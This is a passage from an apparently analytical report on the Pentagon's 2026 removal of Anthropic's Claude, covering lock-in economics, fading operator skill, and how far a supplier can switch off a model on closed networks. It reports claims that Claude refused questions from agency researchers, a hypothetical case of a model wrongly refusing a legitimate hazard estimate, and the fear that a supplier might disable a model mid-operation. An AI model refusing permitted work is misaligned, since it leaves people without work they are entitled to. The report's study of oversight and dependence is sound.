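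In February 2026, Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, drawing on Defense One, gave a much lower estimate of three months or more for removing Claude. In that time operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into models, find new ways to share data with the intelligence agencies, and check that the replacements worked as expected.

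The two estimates may describe different situations. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley said that the whole process, from inviting proposals to authorisation, "could be 18 months". That includes choosing a supplier, so the security approval alone should take less. A model already approved for the same network can skip most of this process. Saunders's figure is plausible for a supplier new to classified work but probably too high where a second approved model is available.

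Hegseth has tried to shorten the approval process. He said that barriers such as authority to operate were "now treated as operational risks", according to Air University, an Air Force institution, and he set up a team that can waive any requirement not written into law. Faster approval helps a military replace a tool as well as adopt one, but it also lets in software that reviewers have examined less closely. *The Business of Military AI*, a report by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, notes that Hegseth also halved the staff of the office that oversees the testing of major weapons. With fewer testers, the Pentagon is less likely to learn that a tool needs replacing.

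### Smaller staffs and fading skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of fading skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator to take over when the automation fails. But the operator's skill fades without practice, and the better the automation, the less often she practises. She also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine work. Bainbridge noted that early automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience.

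The same thing can happen to a targeting staff. An officer who built target folders by hand in Iraq can probably do it again, slowly. But if officers serve three-year tours and newcomers learn only the software, after three years nobody in the cell will have done the work by hand, even though no commander decided to give up the skill. The cell may also be far too small by then to work manually, if commanders have cut its staff towards the 20 people used in the Army's exercises.

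There is no direct evidence that Maven's users are losing their skills. A Pentagon official told Reuters that some staff who lost access to Claude went back to searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. They evidently still knew how, but Claude had been on classified networks for little more than a year, and searching a dataset is simpler than planning a strike.

A fallback can also disappear while people still remember how to use it, once its servers are switched off and its contract has ended. Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. At US European Command, a platform based on Maven is replacing the display that used to show where forces are.

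### What users prefer

People who use a model every day learn where it goes wrong. An analyst may know, for example, that it misreads dates in scanned tables, so she checks those and trusts the rest. With a new model she has to learn the weak points from scratch, even if it makes no more mistakes overall. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) argues that familiarity with a model's "quirks" makes users reluctant to change, and that their sense of how often it invents things does not carry over to another system.

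Users told Reuters that they thought Claude was the best model available. An IT contractor said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, and that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the change because operators had only just become comfortable with AI. These sources were anonymous, disliked the order, and did not describe a controlled comparison. Their complaints are still good evidence that they preferred Claude, and such a preference can delay a removal even if it is unjustified. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were using Claude to create new workflows.

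If users prefer a tool because it is better than the alternatives, that is a reason to keep it. Reliance becomes a problem when users stay with a tool they would not choose if they were starting afresh, and they may find it hard to tell which case they are in.

### Contracts and the program of record

Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 gave officials until the end of September to make Maven a program of record. It contained almost two dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Stanley's office was to take over administration of Maven from the geospatial agency, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office was to take over the system's security approvals. All Maven contracts were to move to an agreement the Army already had with Palantir.

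Once Maven has a permanent place in the budget, an office manages it, and anyone who wants to end the programme has to make the case. That office also has a reason to expand the programme. In August the Pentagon appointed a director for it. She is responsible for helping the "seamless expansion and integration" of the platform across the armed forces, according to her official biography, as quoted by DefenseScoop (2026).

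Feinberg gave other reasons for the change, including rigorous testing and clear responsibility for the system's performance. If the office delivers these, a future secretary will find it easier to judge whether Maven deserves its funding. But Feinberg also told officials to adjust the timetable if a step would disrupt the delivery of Maven to its users, so continuity would take priority over the schedule. Probasco called the schedule aggressive for a programme that had grown so fast, and said it had grown because "people like it".

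In 2025 the Army merged 75 agreements with Palantir into one, worth up to $10 billion over ten years and covering Maven licences among other products. The $10 billion is a ceiling and does not oblige the Army to buy anything. The Brennan Center's list of contracts shows only $71 million committed under the agreement. However, the agreement makes buying from Palantir quicker than holding a new competition. Individual orders can come much closer to their limits. By September 2025 one Army order for Maven had $292.7 million committed out of a possible $328.9 million, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter that follows the company.

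Licensing creates a different kind of dependence. Stanley said he would rather pay for a licence than own software, because the supplier then handles development. The Brennan Center compares such arrangements to the F-35 fighter programme, in which the Pentagon left maintenance to Lockheed Martin early on and has since found it difficult to oversee repairs and control costs.

In Maven, Palantir also controls the definitions in the ontology. Suppose a record counts as a "confirmed launcher" once two sources agree. If Palantir's engineers change that rule, or what counts as a source, every list in the system changes too. An article in War on the Rocks argues that open technical interfaces do not solve this, because they let another company's software connect to the platform but leave the definitions with the vendor. It accepts that the US military may have to depend on commercial platforms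 to some extent, but argues that the military should keep authority over the definitions those platforms use.

### Orders to adopt

On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the order against Claude, Hegseth signed a strategy memo for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). In it, he told the department to become an "AI-first" force, called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name an official in charge of integrating AI and to pick at least three projects to speed up.

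Two of Hegseth's instructions could make it harder for a command to give up a tool. He ordered measurements of how much staff use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and said the results would largely decide which systems get money. A commander who has her staff use a doubtful tool less often until it is fixed therefore puts its funding at risk, and the tool may be gone when the fix arrives. Hegseth also said that officials would review the budgets of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI. The obvious way to keep Bainbridge's operators in practice is to hold exercises in which staff pick targets by hand, but a command that does so may lose money.

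Hegseth went further and asked staffs to redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when they were first written. A staff can remove software it has added to an old procedure, but it may have no earlier version to return to if it designed the procedure around the software.

Other parts of the memo should make individual tools easier to replace. It requires programme managers to insist on modular designs, which let another company connect its product without the main contractor's help. It also requires AI suppliers to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. A staff that changes versions every few months will have to test its workflows regularly, and the same tests would work for a change of supplier. Saunders quoted 12 to 18 months for a replacement, so the Pentagon will have to speed up its approvals a great deal to meet the 30-day target. If it succeeds,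 its commands will depend less on any one company but more on AI in general.

### Data shared with allies

A tool is also harder to remove when allied forces keep their data in it. European Command and Stanley's office developed an environment called Sky Blue, in which the United States, NATO and the European Union coordinate military aid and training for Ukraine. It hosts the War Data Platform, the Pentagon's main store of data for operations. To leave such a system, the United States would first have to agree with its partners on another place for the shared records, then wait for each partner to get its own security approval for the new software.

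No public evidence shows that an ally's objection has stopped the Pentagon from removing an AI tool, so the allies' dependence is so far mostly a reason to expect trouble later. Changing the language model need not affect the allies at all if the shared records stay where they are. The dependence will deepen if more partners join. Stanley told Congress that Maven had more than 50,000 users in May 2026, and by September his office was working with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and with a few more allies in NATO and Asia.

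### The economics of lock-in

Economists have studied how a product can keep its lead after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. W. Brian Arthur gave the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, users take turns choosing between two technologies, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

Suppose intelligence officers value platform A at 10 and platform B at 8, logistics officers value A at 8 and B at 10, and each existing user adds 1 to a platform's value. If the first three people to choose are intelligence officers, they all choose A. The next logistics officer values A at 8 + 3 = 11 and B at 10, so she chooses A too, and so does everybody after her. If three logistics officers had chosen first, everybody would have ended up with B. The outcome depends on who chooses first, and the winner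 could be the worse platform for most of its users.

The model fits Maven fairly well. A command that joins now can use existing data feeds, training courses and other commands' applications. But this kind of growth does not show that Maven is inferior to the alternatives. Critics of Arthur, notably Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, have argued that well-known examples of inferior products winning, such as the QWERTY keyboard, do not withstand scrutiny. Maven may be spreading because it is better than the systems it replaces, as Samuelson and Probasco suggest.

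Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer surveyed the research on switching costs in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). Suppliers can charge more when their customers would find it expensive to leave, so they often offer a bargain at first and raise the price later. Suppose a rival offers equally good software for $10 million a year, and switching would cost the buyer another $6 million. Over three years, the rival's software would cost $36 million including the switch, so the current supplier can charge up to $12 million a year before the buyer would save money by leaving.

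Bright and colleagues report that in 2021 the US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than Google's equivalent would have cost, to avoid even higher switching costs. The Pentagon may struggle to tell whether it is in the same position with Maven, because it buys the licences as a commercial product, which the Brennan Center says exempts Palantir from providing certified cost data.

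### When removal is worth the cost

The causes described so far raise the cost of removing a tool, but removal can still be the right choice if the tool does enough harm. A simple rule compares the two sides. Removal pays if

h × H > S + L × T

*h* is the harm avoided per day by removing the tool, *H* is the number of days counted, *S* is the cost of replacing the tool, *L* is the daily loss while the staff have no such tool, and *T* is the number of days until a replacement works. Harms and losses must be in the same unit, such as the value of what the tool does in one day of peace.

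The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from any real tool. Each row shows the daily harm above which removing the tool is worthwhile.

| Situation | H | S | L | T | Harm per day needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 180 | 20 | 1 | 60 | 0.44 |
| War | 180 | 20 | 5 | 60 | 1.78 |
| War, with double the replacement cost | 180 | 40 | 5 | 60 | 1.89 |
| War, with a replacement ready in 10 days | 180 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 0.39 |
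| War, seen by a commander who leaves in 60 days | 60 | 20 | 5 | 60 | 5.33 |

In war the delay matters far more than the replacement cost, because 60 days without the tool means a loss of 300, while the replacement costs only 20. A command at war that can have a substitute running in 10 days needs less evidence of harm than a peacetime command that has to wait 60. If certification takes 12 to 18 months, no replacement arrives within the 180 days, so the loss lasts the whole period and the rule becomes *h* > *L* + *S*/*H*. In war the harm then has to exceed 5.11 a day, which is more than the tool is worth.

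War can also make the tool more harmful. A detector that mislabels lorries wastes analysts' time in peace but may get drivers killed in war. Suppose its harm in peace is 0.5 a day, just enough to justify removal. If war multiplies both the harm and the benefit by five, the harm becomes 2.5, well above the 1.78 then needed to justify removal. War is a reason to keep a tool only when war raises the tool's benefit by more than its harm.

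A commander rarely knows how much harm a tool does. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it has a fault that does 10 units of harm a day, the expected harm is 1 unit a day. She should remove it in peace but keep it in war. If a test raised her estimate to 20 percent, the expected harm would double to 2 units a day, and she should remove the tool even in war. Cuts to testing can therefore keep a faulty tool in use because nobody has found enough evidence against it.

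If she lost the tool, she would notice the next morning, when the summaries stopped coming. Much of the harm it does may fall on people in another country, months later, and an inquiry may never trace it to the software. She may therefore put *h* too low, even if she weighs both honestly.

### The fear of being slower than an enemy

Many defenders of military AI think a state that gives up such tools alone will lose to one that keeps them. "The way we've always done it is the most risky course of action," Stanley said in September. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a more general version of the argument, about whole societies in which AI might take over more and more of the work of companies, governments and culture. People or institutions that hold back lose ground to those that don't, so each has a reason to keep adopting AI even if everyone would be better off with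 more human control.

For two rival armed forces, the argument has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 3 points if neither uses AI to choose targets and 2 if both do, because mistakes and accidental escalation are rarer without it. If only one side uses it, that side gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by using AI whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't use it and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. So both use it and get 2, although both would get 3 if neither did. Neither can gain by giving it up alone, so they would need an agreement that each could check the other was keeping.

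The conclusion depends on the value of 0 given to withdrawing alone, which assumes that the slower side loses badly. The Iran war gives some reason to doubt that assumption. US forces struck 13,000 targets in a little over a month, yet nine months after the first attack Iran was still striking US forces in the region, and few oil tankers were passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). If withdrawing alone had a value of 2.5 instead of 0, a state facing a rival with AI would do better without AI.

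One inconclusive war does not settle whether faster targeting is useful. It may have spared the United States losses, and speed could matter far more against an enemy with equal forces. Speed clearly matters in shooting down missiles, because the defender has only minutes. The argument for speed is much weaker when a staff spends months planning strikes on buildings.

Competition also gives a state no reason to keep a particular supplier. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models during a war, so it never had to fight without a model. If the argument from competition is right, armed forces will go on using AI of some kind, and so far they have.

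### Militaries do retire tools that fail

Armed forces have often given up equipment that did not work, including software. Maven grew by replacing older systems, each of which once had its own users and budget. Special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's first detectors because they were useless. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touchscreen controls had made mistakes more likely, and in 2019 the US Navy announced that it would return to mechanical throttles on its destroyers.

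In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented reality headsets. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and a congressman revealed that most of the soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. According to the Brennan Center, the Army had never defined basic measures of whether soldiers would find the headset comfortable enough for battle. In 2025 the Army moved the work to another company, Anduril, and kept the programme going.

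In most of these cases the people using the equipment could see or feel that it was failing. The soldiers with headsets felt ill, the operators in Somalia could compare the detector's boxes with the video, and the Navy had a damaged ship. A system that nominates targets can fail in ways its users don't notice. If it labels a family's lorry as a launcher and an aircraft destroys it, the staff may record a successful strike, and that record will stand unless somebody finds out who was in the lorry. Competition with an enemy will not expose the error, because it pushes militaries to drop tools that lose battles, and a tool can help win battles while also getting civilians killed.

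## The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems in 2026

The Pentagon's order to remove Claude grew out of a contract dispute, not bad results. The Navy, by contrast, gave up its touchscreens after a fatal collision. Many users thought Claude was the best model available, and Centcom was about to use it in a war. The removal is a demanding test of how dependence works, because the staff wanted to keep the tool, had built workflows around it and had no other model on their classified networks.

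### The contract dispute

In January 2026 Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later appeals court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept all lawful uses. Amodei refused on 26 February.

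Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, defended the two exceptions on different grounds. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. On fully autonomous weapons, he argued that today's models are too unreliable, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable.

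The Pentagon worried mainly that Claude might fail or refuse an instruction during an operation. After the January raid that captured Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its model. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he had imagined a refusal during the next such raid that "left our people at risk", according to Fortune (2026). He also told Pirate Wires that he couldn't know "every exception for a three-million-person department". In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), officials called it unworkable to argue with a supplier over individual uses.

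Amodei replied that the exceptions covered "high-level usage areas" and left operational decisions to the military, according to another Fortune article (2026). He was probably right about most work, since a planner who wants a summary of Iranian radar sites, for example, has no reason to consult Anthropic.

Borderline cases are harder. If a ship's defences choose and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves because no sailor could react in time, lawyers might disagree about whether they are a fully autonomous weapon. If counterintelligence officers buy the location records of everyone who passed a naval base, hoping to find one spy, that is arguably both counterintelligence, which Amodei supports, and mass surveillance of Americans, which he opposes. Someone has to decide such cases, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon wanted to leave that to the other.

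The Pentagon offered new wording shortly before the deadline. According to CBS News, Anthropic said the new wording came with legal language that would let the military disregard the safeguards "at will". OpenAI, one of the companies that replaced Anthropic, says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits much like the ones it had rejected. It may have kept more say over what counts as a breach, but that isn't clear from OpenAI's description.

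The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had ever objected to a particular military operation. Amodei wrote that it had not. But the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government gave the appeals court evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms, and that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Both accounts could be true if an official asked whether the terms allowed some plan and Anthropic simply answered no.

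In November Michael complained more broadly that the terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Claude's use inside Maven, but he may have meant Anthropic's ordinary terms rather than the looser ones it gave the military.

Before the deadline, according to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from specified government systems and contracts. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. They are not quite contradictory, because a tool that a force can't spare does the most damage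 when it fails. Still, the Pentagon kept using Claude through the start of a war. Its leaders apparently worried more about losing Claude at once than about keeping it for six months.

### A deadline that moved

Trump's order of 27 February applied to most federal agencies immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS. "We don't need it," he wrote, in a post quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*. The attack on Iran began the next day. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

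Three days later Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, starting with systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that she also allowed exemptions for activities that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". Offices seeking an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected a flurry of requests.

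The Pentagon missed its late August deadline partly because Davies had issued a second memo that extended it, though the BBC could not explain the delay in October. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) had revealed the second memo in July. Dated 2 April, it was almost identical to the first, but it gave offices 180 days from the new date and no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

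| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

Much of the extra time was spent passing the order down. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, on 21 May, 49 days after the second memo. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, another 49 days later, though it had apparently told some of them earlier. A contractor who first learned of the requirement from that notice had 23 days to find every use of Anthropic's products and 54 days to remove them. More than half of the 180 days had passed before such a contractor had to change any software.

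Even finding the products that used Claude was difficult. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application depends on Claude. For example, a parts supplier might use a scheduling program whose maker sends some requests to Claude through a cloud service. To find out, the supplier would have to ask the maker, who might have to ask someone else.

Some offices also had a reason to wait that didn't depend on preferring Claude. According to Military Times, a federal agency's chief information officer told Reuters that the agency would move slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. If the order was withdrawn, an office that had waited could avoid paying to replace Claude and possibly paying again to switch back.

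The bet had some basis, since in April Trump said Anthropic was "shaping up" and company executives were meeting officials at the White House. But the Pentagon did not relent, and one of its officials told Reuters that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over the issue.

### Finding a replacement

In February, Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on its unclassified systems, and their makers had lifted the ordinary safeguards for that use, according to Axios. Grok's maker, xAI, had recently signed an agreement for classified work, but Axios's sources doubted that Grok could be an equivalent replacement for Claude.

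In early March, three days after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon began testing replacements for Claude with 25 "power users", people who already relied heavily on AI tools, at five theatre commands. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the trials included models from OpenAI and Google. Later that month, OpenAI began selling its services to US agencies through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*.

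The war made a quick change harder. On 17 March Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In late April the Pentagon added two newer Gemini models to its AI portal (Salcedo, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, 2026).

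The main contracts for classified networks followed on 1 May, nine weeks after the order. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-source models. SpaceX had by then taken over xAI, the maker of Grok. The contracts only let the companies begin integration, and the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for classified use in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Grok was already running inside Maven by then, as Stanley testified that month.

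### Whether Claude was still in Maven

On 10 September Michael told reporters that the move was about 90 percent complete and that Maven had stopped using Claude "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and a spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. The BBC had asked because its sources said Claude was still widely used. Its article, republished by MyJoyOnline, is hard to reconcile with Michael's account.

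| | Michael, 10 September | The BBC's sources, early October |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Maven | Replaced months earlier | Embedded in the platform |
| Claude in operations against Iran | Not mentioned | In use the previous week |
| Claude elsewhere | About 10 percent of the move remaining | In use for research, analysis and intelligence |
| Who was speaking | A named official who had pressed the case against Anthropic | Unnamed people, including former officials and contractors |

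Michael's percentage is hard to interpret because he did not say what he was counting. In *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, Constantin (2026) took it as a share of the classified AI workload, but Michael may have been counting systems. Suppose the military had 100 classified systems that used a language model, and ten of them handled most of the intelligence on Iran. If the Pentagon moved the other 90 off Claude, an official could truthfully report 90 percent while most of the war's requests still went to Claude.

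The figure had also stopped rising. By late August, Michael had already told Breitbart, a conservative news site, that the Pentagon had deleted "over 90%" of Anthropic's software from all its systems, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. He may have been rounding, or counting all systems on one occasion and only classified ones on the other. The last tenth may also have been much harder to remove.

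The accounts can be partly reconciled. The week before the October statement began on Monday 28 September, one day before the final deadline, so staff could have used Claude that Monday and still met the deadline. They could also have used Claude against Iran through software other than Maven, or under an exemption. Davies allowed exemptions for this kind of work, though the Pentagon has not said whether it granted any.

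Whether Claude was still in Maven is harder to settle. Michael was in a position to know, but he wanted the removal to look successful. Some of the BBC's sources had left the government or worked for contractors, and may have been describing Maven as they remembered it. Stanley's testimony shows that Maven had a substitute for Claude by June, but a platform can run two models at once. The BBC's broader claim, that some military work still depended on Claude in September, is better supported because Michael had said that a tenth of the move was unfinished.

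The logs of Palantir's software could settle the matter, because they should show which model received each request, when and from which user account. If they contain no requests to Claude after early July, Michael's description of Maven is right. Requests to Claude from Centcom in late September would show that it is wrong, unless they came from a test account. The list of exemptions and the dates when Claude lost authorisation on each network would explain any remaining use. The Pentagon could give Congress weekly totals of requests without revealing any targets.

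The October statement may also have been too broad. On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. Freedom Bunker quotes his reply as "Not for sort of war activities". He added that the Pentagon was not using Claude for supply chain work or for anything Anthropic refused to do. He did not say that all use had ceased, so other uses may have continued. One possibility is cyber defence with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Michael had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May, and one of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees had used it throughout the dispute. His answer does not establish that anyone was still using it in November.

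### How well the replacements work

Michael said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". The IT contractor who complained of Grok's inconsistent answers may also be right, since a model can be both fast and inconsistent. The versions also matter, because Michael was comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with a model that the Pentagon was removing and had little reason to update.

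The trials might have provided better evidence, but the official who described them to Bloomberg in May would not share any measurements or rankings. The official did say that the models responded differently to the same prompts and that adjusting the prompts for each model improved the results. This supports the view that workflows written for Claude had to be rewritten as well as connected to a new model. The power users also resisted less than the Pentagon had expected, although some had thought they would prefer Claude.

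Those trials ran on a platform separate from Maven, so they could not show how a model would perform with Maven's data and workflows. They also averaged only five users per command, and keen users of AI may adapt to a new model more easily than most staff. A stronger test would give Claude and its replacement several hundred past intelligence questions with known answers inside Maven, then compare their errors, omissions and speed. If the Pentagon ran such a test before it removed Claude, it has not published the results.

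Staff, including developers who had used Claude Code and others who went back to Excel, lost some capability during the change. A senior official acknowledged the developers' frustration but told Reuters that they should not have relied on a single tool. Nobody has published an estimate of the hours lost or linked the change to a missed warning or a bad strike.

An official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, which could not connect to an inbox or other programs. Those restrictions would slow down any model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well Claude's replacements perform.

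### Halting, replacing and doing without

The Pentagon did not try to stop using Claude immediately. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Administrators could presumably have blocked Claude within minutes too. But in February they had no other model on those networks to switch to, and the war began the next day. The Pentagon's leaders chose not to go without a model, so the case can't show how badly operations would have suffered without Claude.

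Replacing Claude took a little over seven months (220 days) from the order to the October statement, if that statement was accurate for military operations. This was between the early estimates of three months or more and 12 to 18 months. Claude seems to have been replaced sooner in Maven. If "months ago" meant at least two months before 10 September, the replacement was in place by about early July, roughly four and a half months after the order.

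That sequence is surprising because Claude seemed most deeply embedded in Maven. A likely explanation is that one company, Palantir, could rebuild the workflows for everyone who used the platform. Elsewhere, separate offices and contractors had to receive the removal order, find the software and change it themselves. The number of separate places that use a language model may therefore delay its removal more than the depth of its integration in any one of them. This conclusion depends on Michael's disputed account of Maven and would need revising if the logs showed Claude there in September.

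The lack of a substitute on classified networks probably caused the most delay at the start, and the slow passage of orders caused more later. Users' loyalty to Claude mattered less. It led to some delay and complaints, but the power users were willing to try other models and most staff obeyed. Rebuilding the workflows took effort, and Michael's claims about Maven suggest it took months rather than years.

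Some conditions also made the removal easier. The president had given the order in public, several American companies were eager to take over the work, and Anthropic had promised to help with the transition and keep its models available for as long as the military needed them. An officer who suspected that a targeting tool was mislabelling lorries would have no such support, and would first have to persuade her superiors that the fault was real. The case is therefore better evidence that a determined government can change suppliers during a war than that a command will give up a tool because it is doing harm.

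The Pentagon was adding other language models while it removed Claude, so it never tried to work without them. More than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its AI portal by May. Some staff went back to Excel because they lacked a tool, but nobody has published a measurement of how much slower or less accurate they became.

The removal may not be permanent. Courts have reached opposite conclusions about the two legal bases for the ban, and in October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling against it (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Some contractors had considered from the start how to remove Claude so that they could restore it quickly. If the ban ends, offices that kept their old prompts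 and test results will find it easier to switch back to Claude.

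## What a supplier can and cannot switch off

Much of the litigation over the ban concerned the fear that Anthropic might interfere with Claude while the military was using it. Whether a supplier can do that depends mainly on who controls the computers that run the model. A language model is a large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn each request into an answer. Anyone who controls the computer can stop the model, replace it or read what people ask it.

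With an ordinary cloud service, the supplier or its cloud partner runs the computers. If a planner asks for a summary of Iranian radar sites, her request goes to a data centre. The supplier could close her account within minutes, install a new version of the model overnight or add a filter that blocks certain requests. On a closed classified network, a third party such as a cloud company or defence contractor runs the model on machines that have no connection to the supplier, and her request never leaves the network.

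### Which powers survive on a closed network

| Route | Cloud service | Closed network run by a third party |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | The supplier can stop or change the model within minutes | None, because there is no connection |
| Updates | The supplier can change the model when it likes | A new version arrives only if the military accepts and installs it |
| Withheld updates | The model slowly goes out of date | The same |
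| Trained refusals | The model may decline some requests | The same, until another model replaces it |
| Usage terms | The supplier can watch for breaches and block them | The supplier has a contract but can't see how people use the model |
| Ending the contract | The service stops | The installed copy still runs, though the right to use it may end |

Developers train a model to decline some requests, such as those for instructions on making a nerve agent. These refusals are part of the model file, so every copy keeps them. A model might wrongly refuse to estimate how a toxic cloud would spread from a bombed factory. Nobody at the company would have made that decision at the time, and the company could not reverse it remotely. The staff using the model would have to reword the question, use another model or wait for a new version.

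Withholding updates takes effect slowly, because the installed copy still performs as well as it did on its first day. But it has no information about weapons that appeared after its training unless staff give it documents about them. A military that expects to receive every new model within 30 days of release, as set out in Hegseth's strategy memo, would be affected sooner than one that keeps the same version for years.

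Usage terms are much weaker on a closed network. For example, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, differs from the commercial version. Commercial Claude has safeguards that examine requests as they arrive and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the safeguard can't change what the model does. If an agency broke the ban on mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would probably have to learn of it from a journalist or a contractor, and could then only complain, sue or leave.

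The operator of the network may still have powers that the supplier lacks. If a contractor's staff administer the servers, they could presumably stop the model, unless the military has kept that access for itself. Another outside company might therefore be able to stop Claude even though Anthropic has no switch. Palantir's assurance that Maven has no kill switch only partly rules this out.

### What Anthropic swore and what the government feared

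The Pentagon's case against Anthropic began with a four-page memo that Emil Michael wrote on 2 March 2026. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of Anthropic's red lines. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off.

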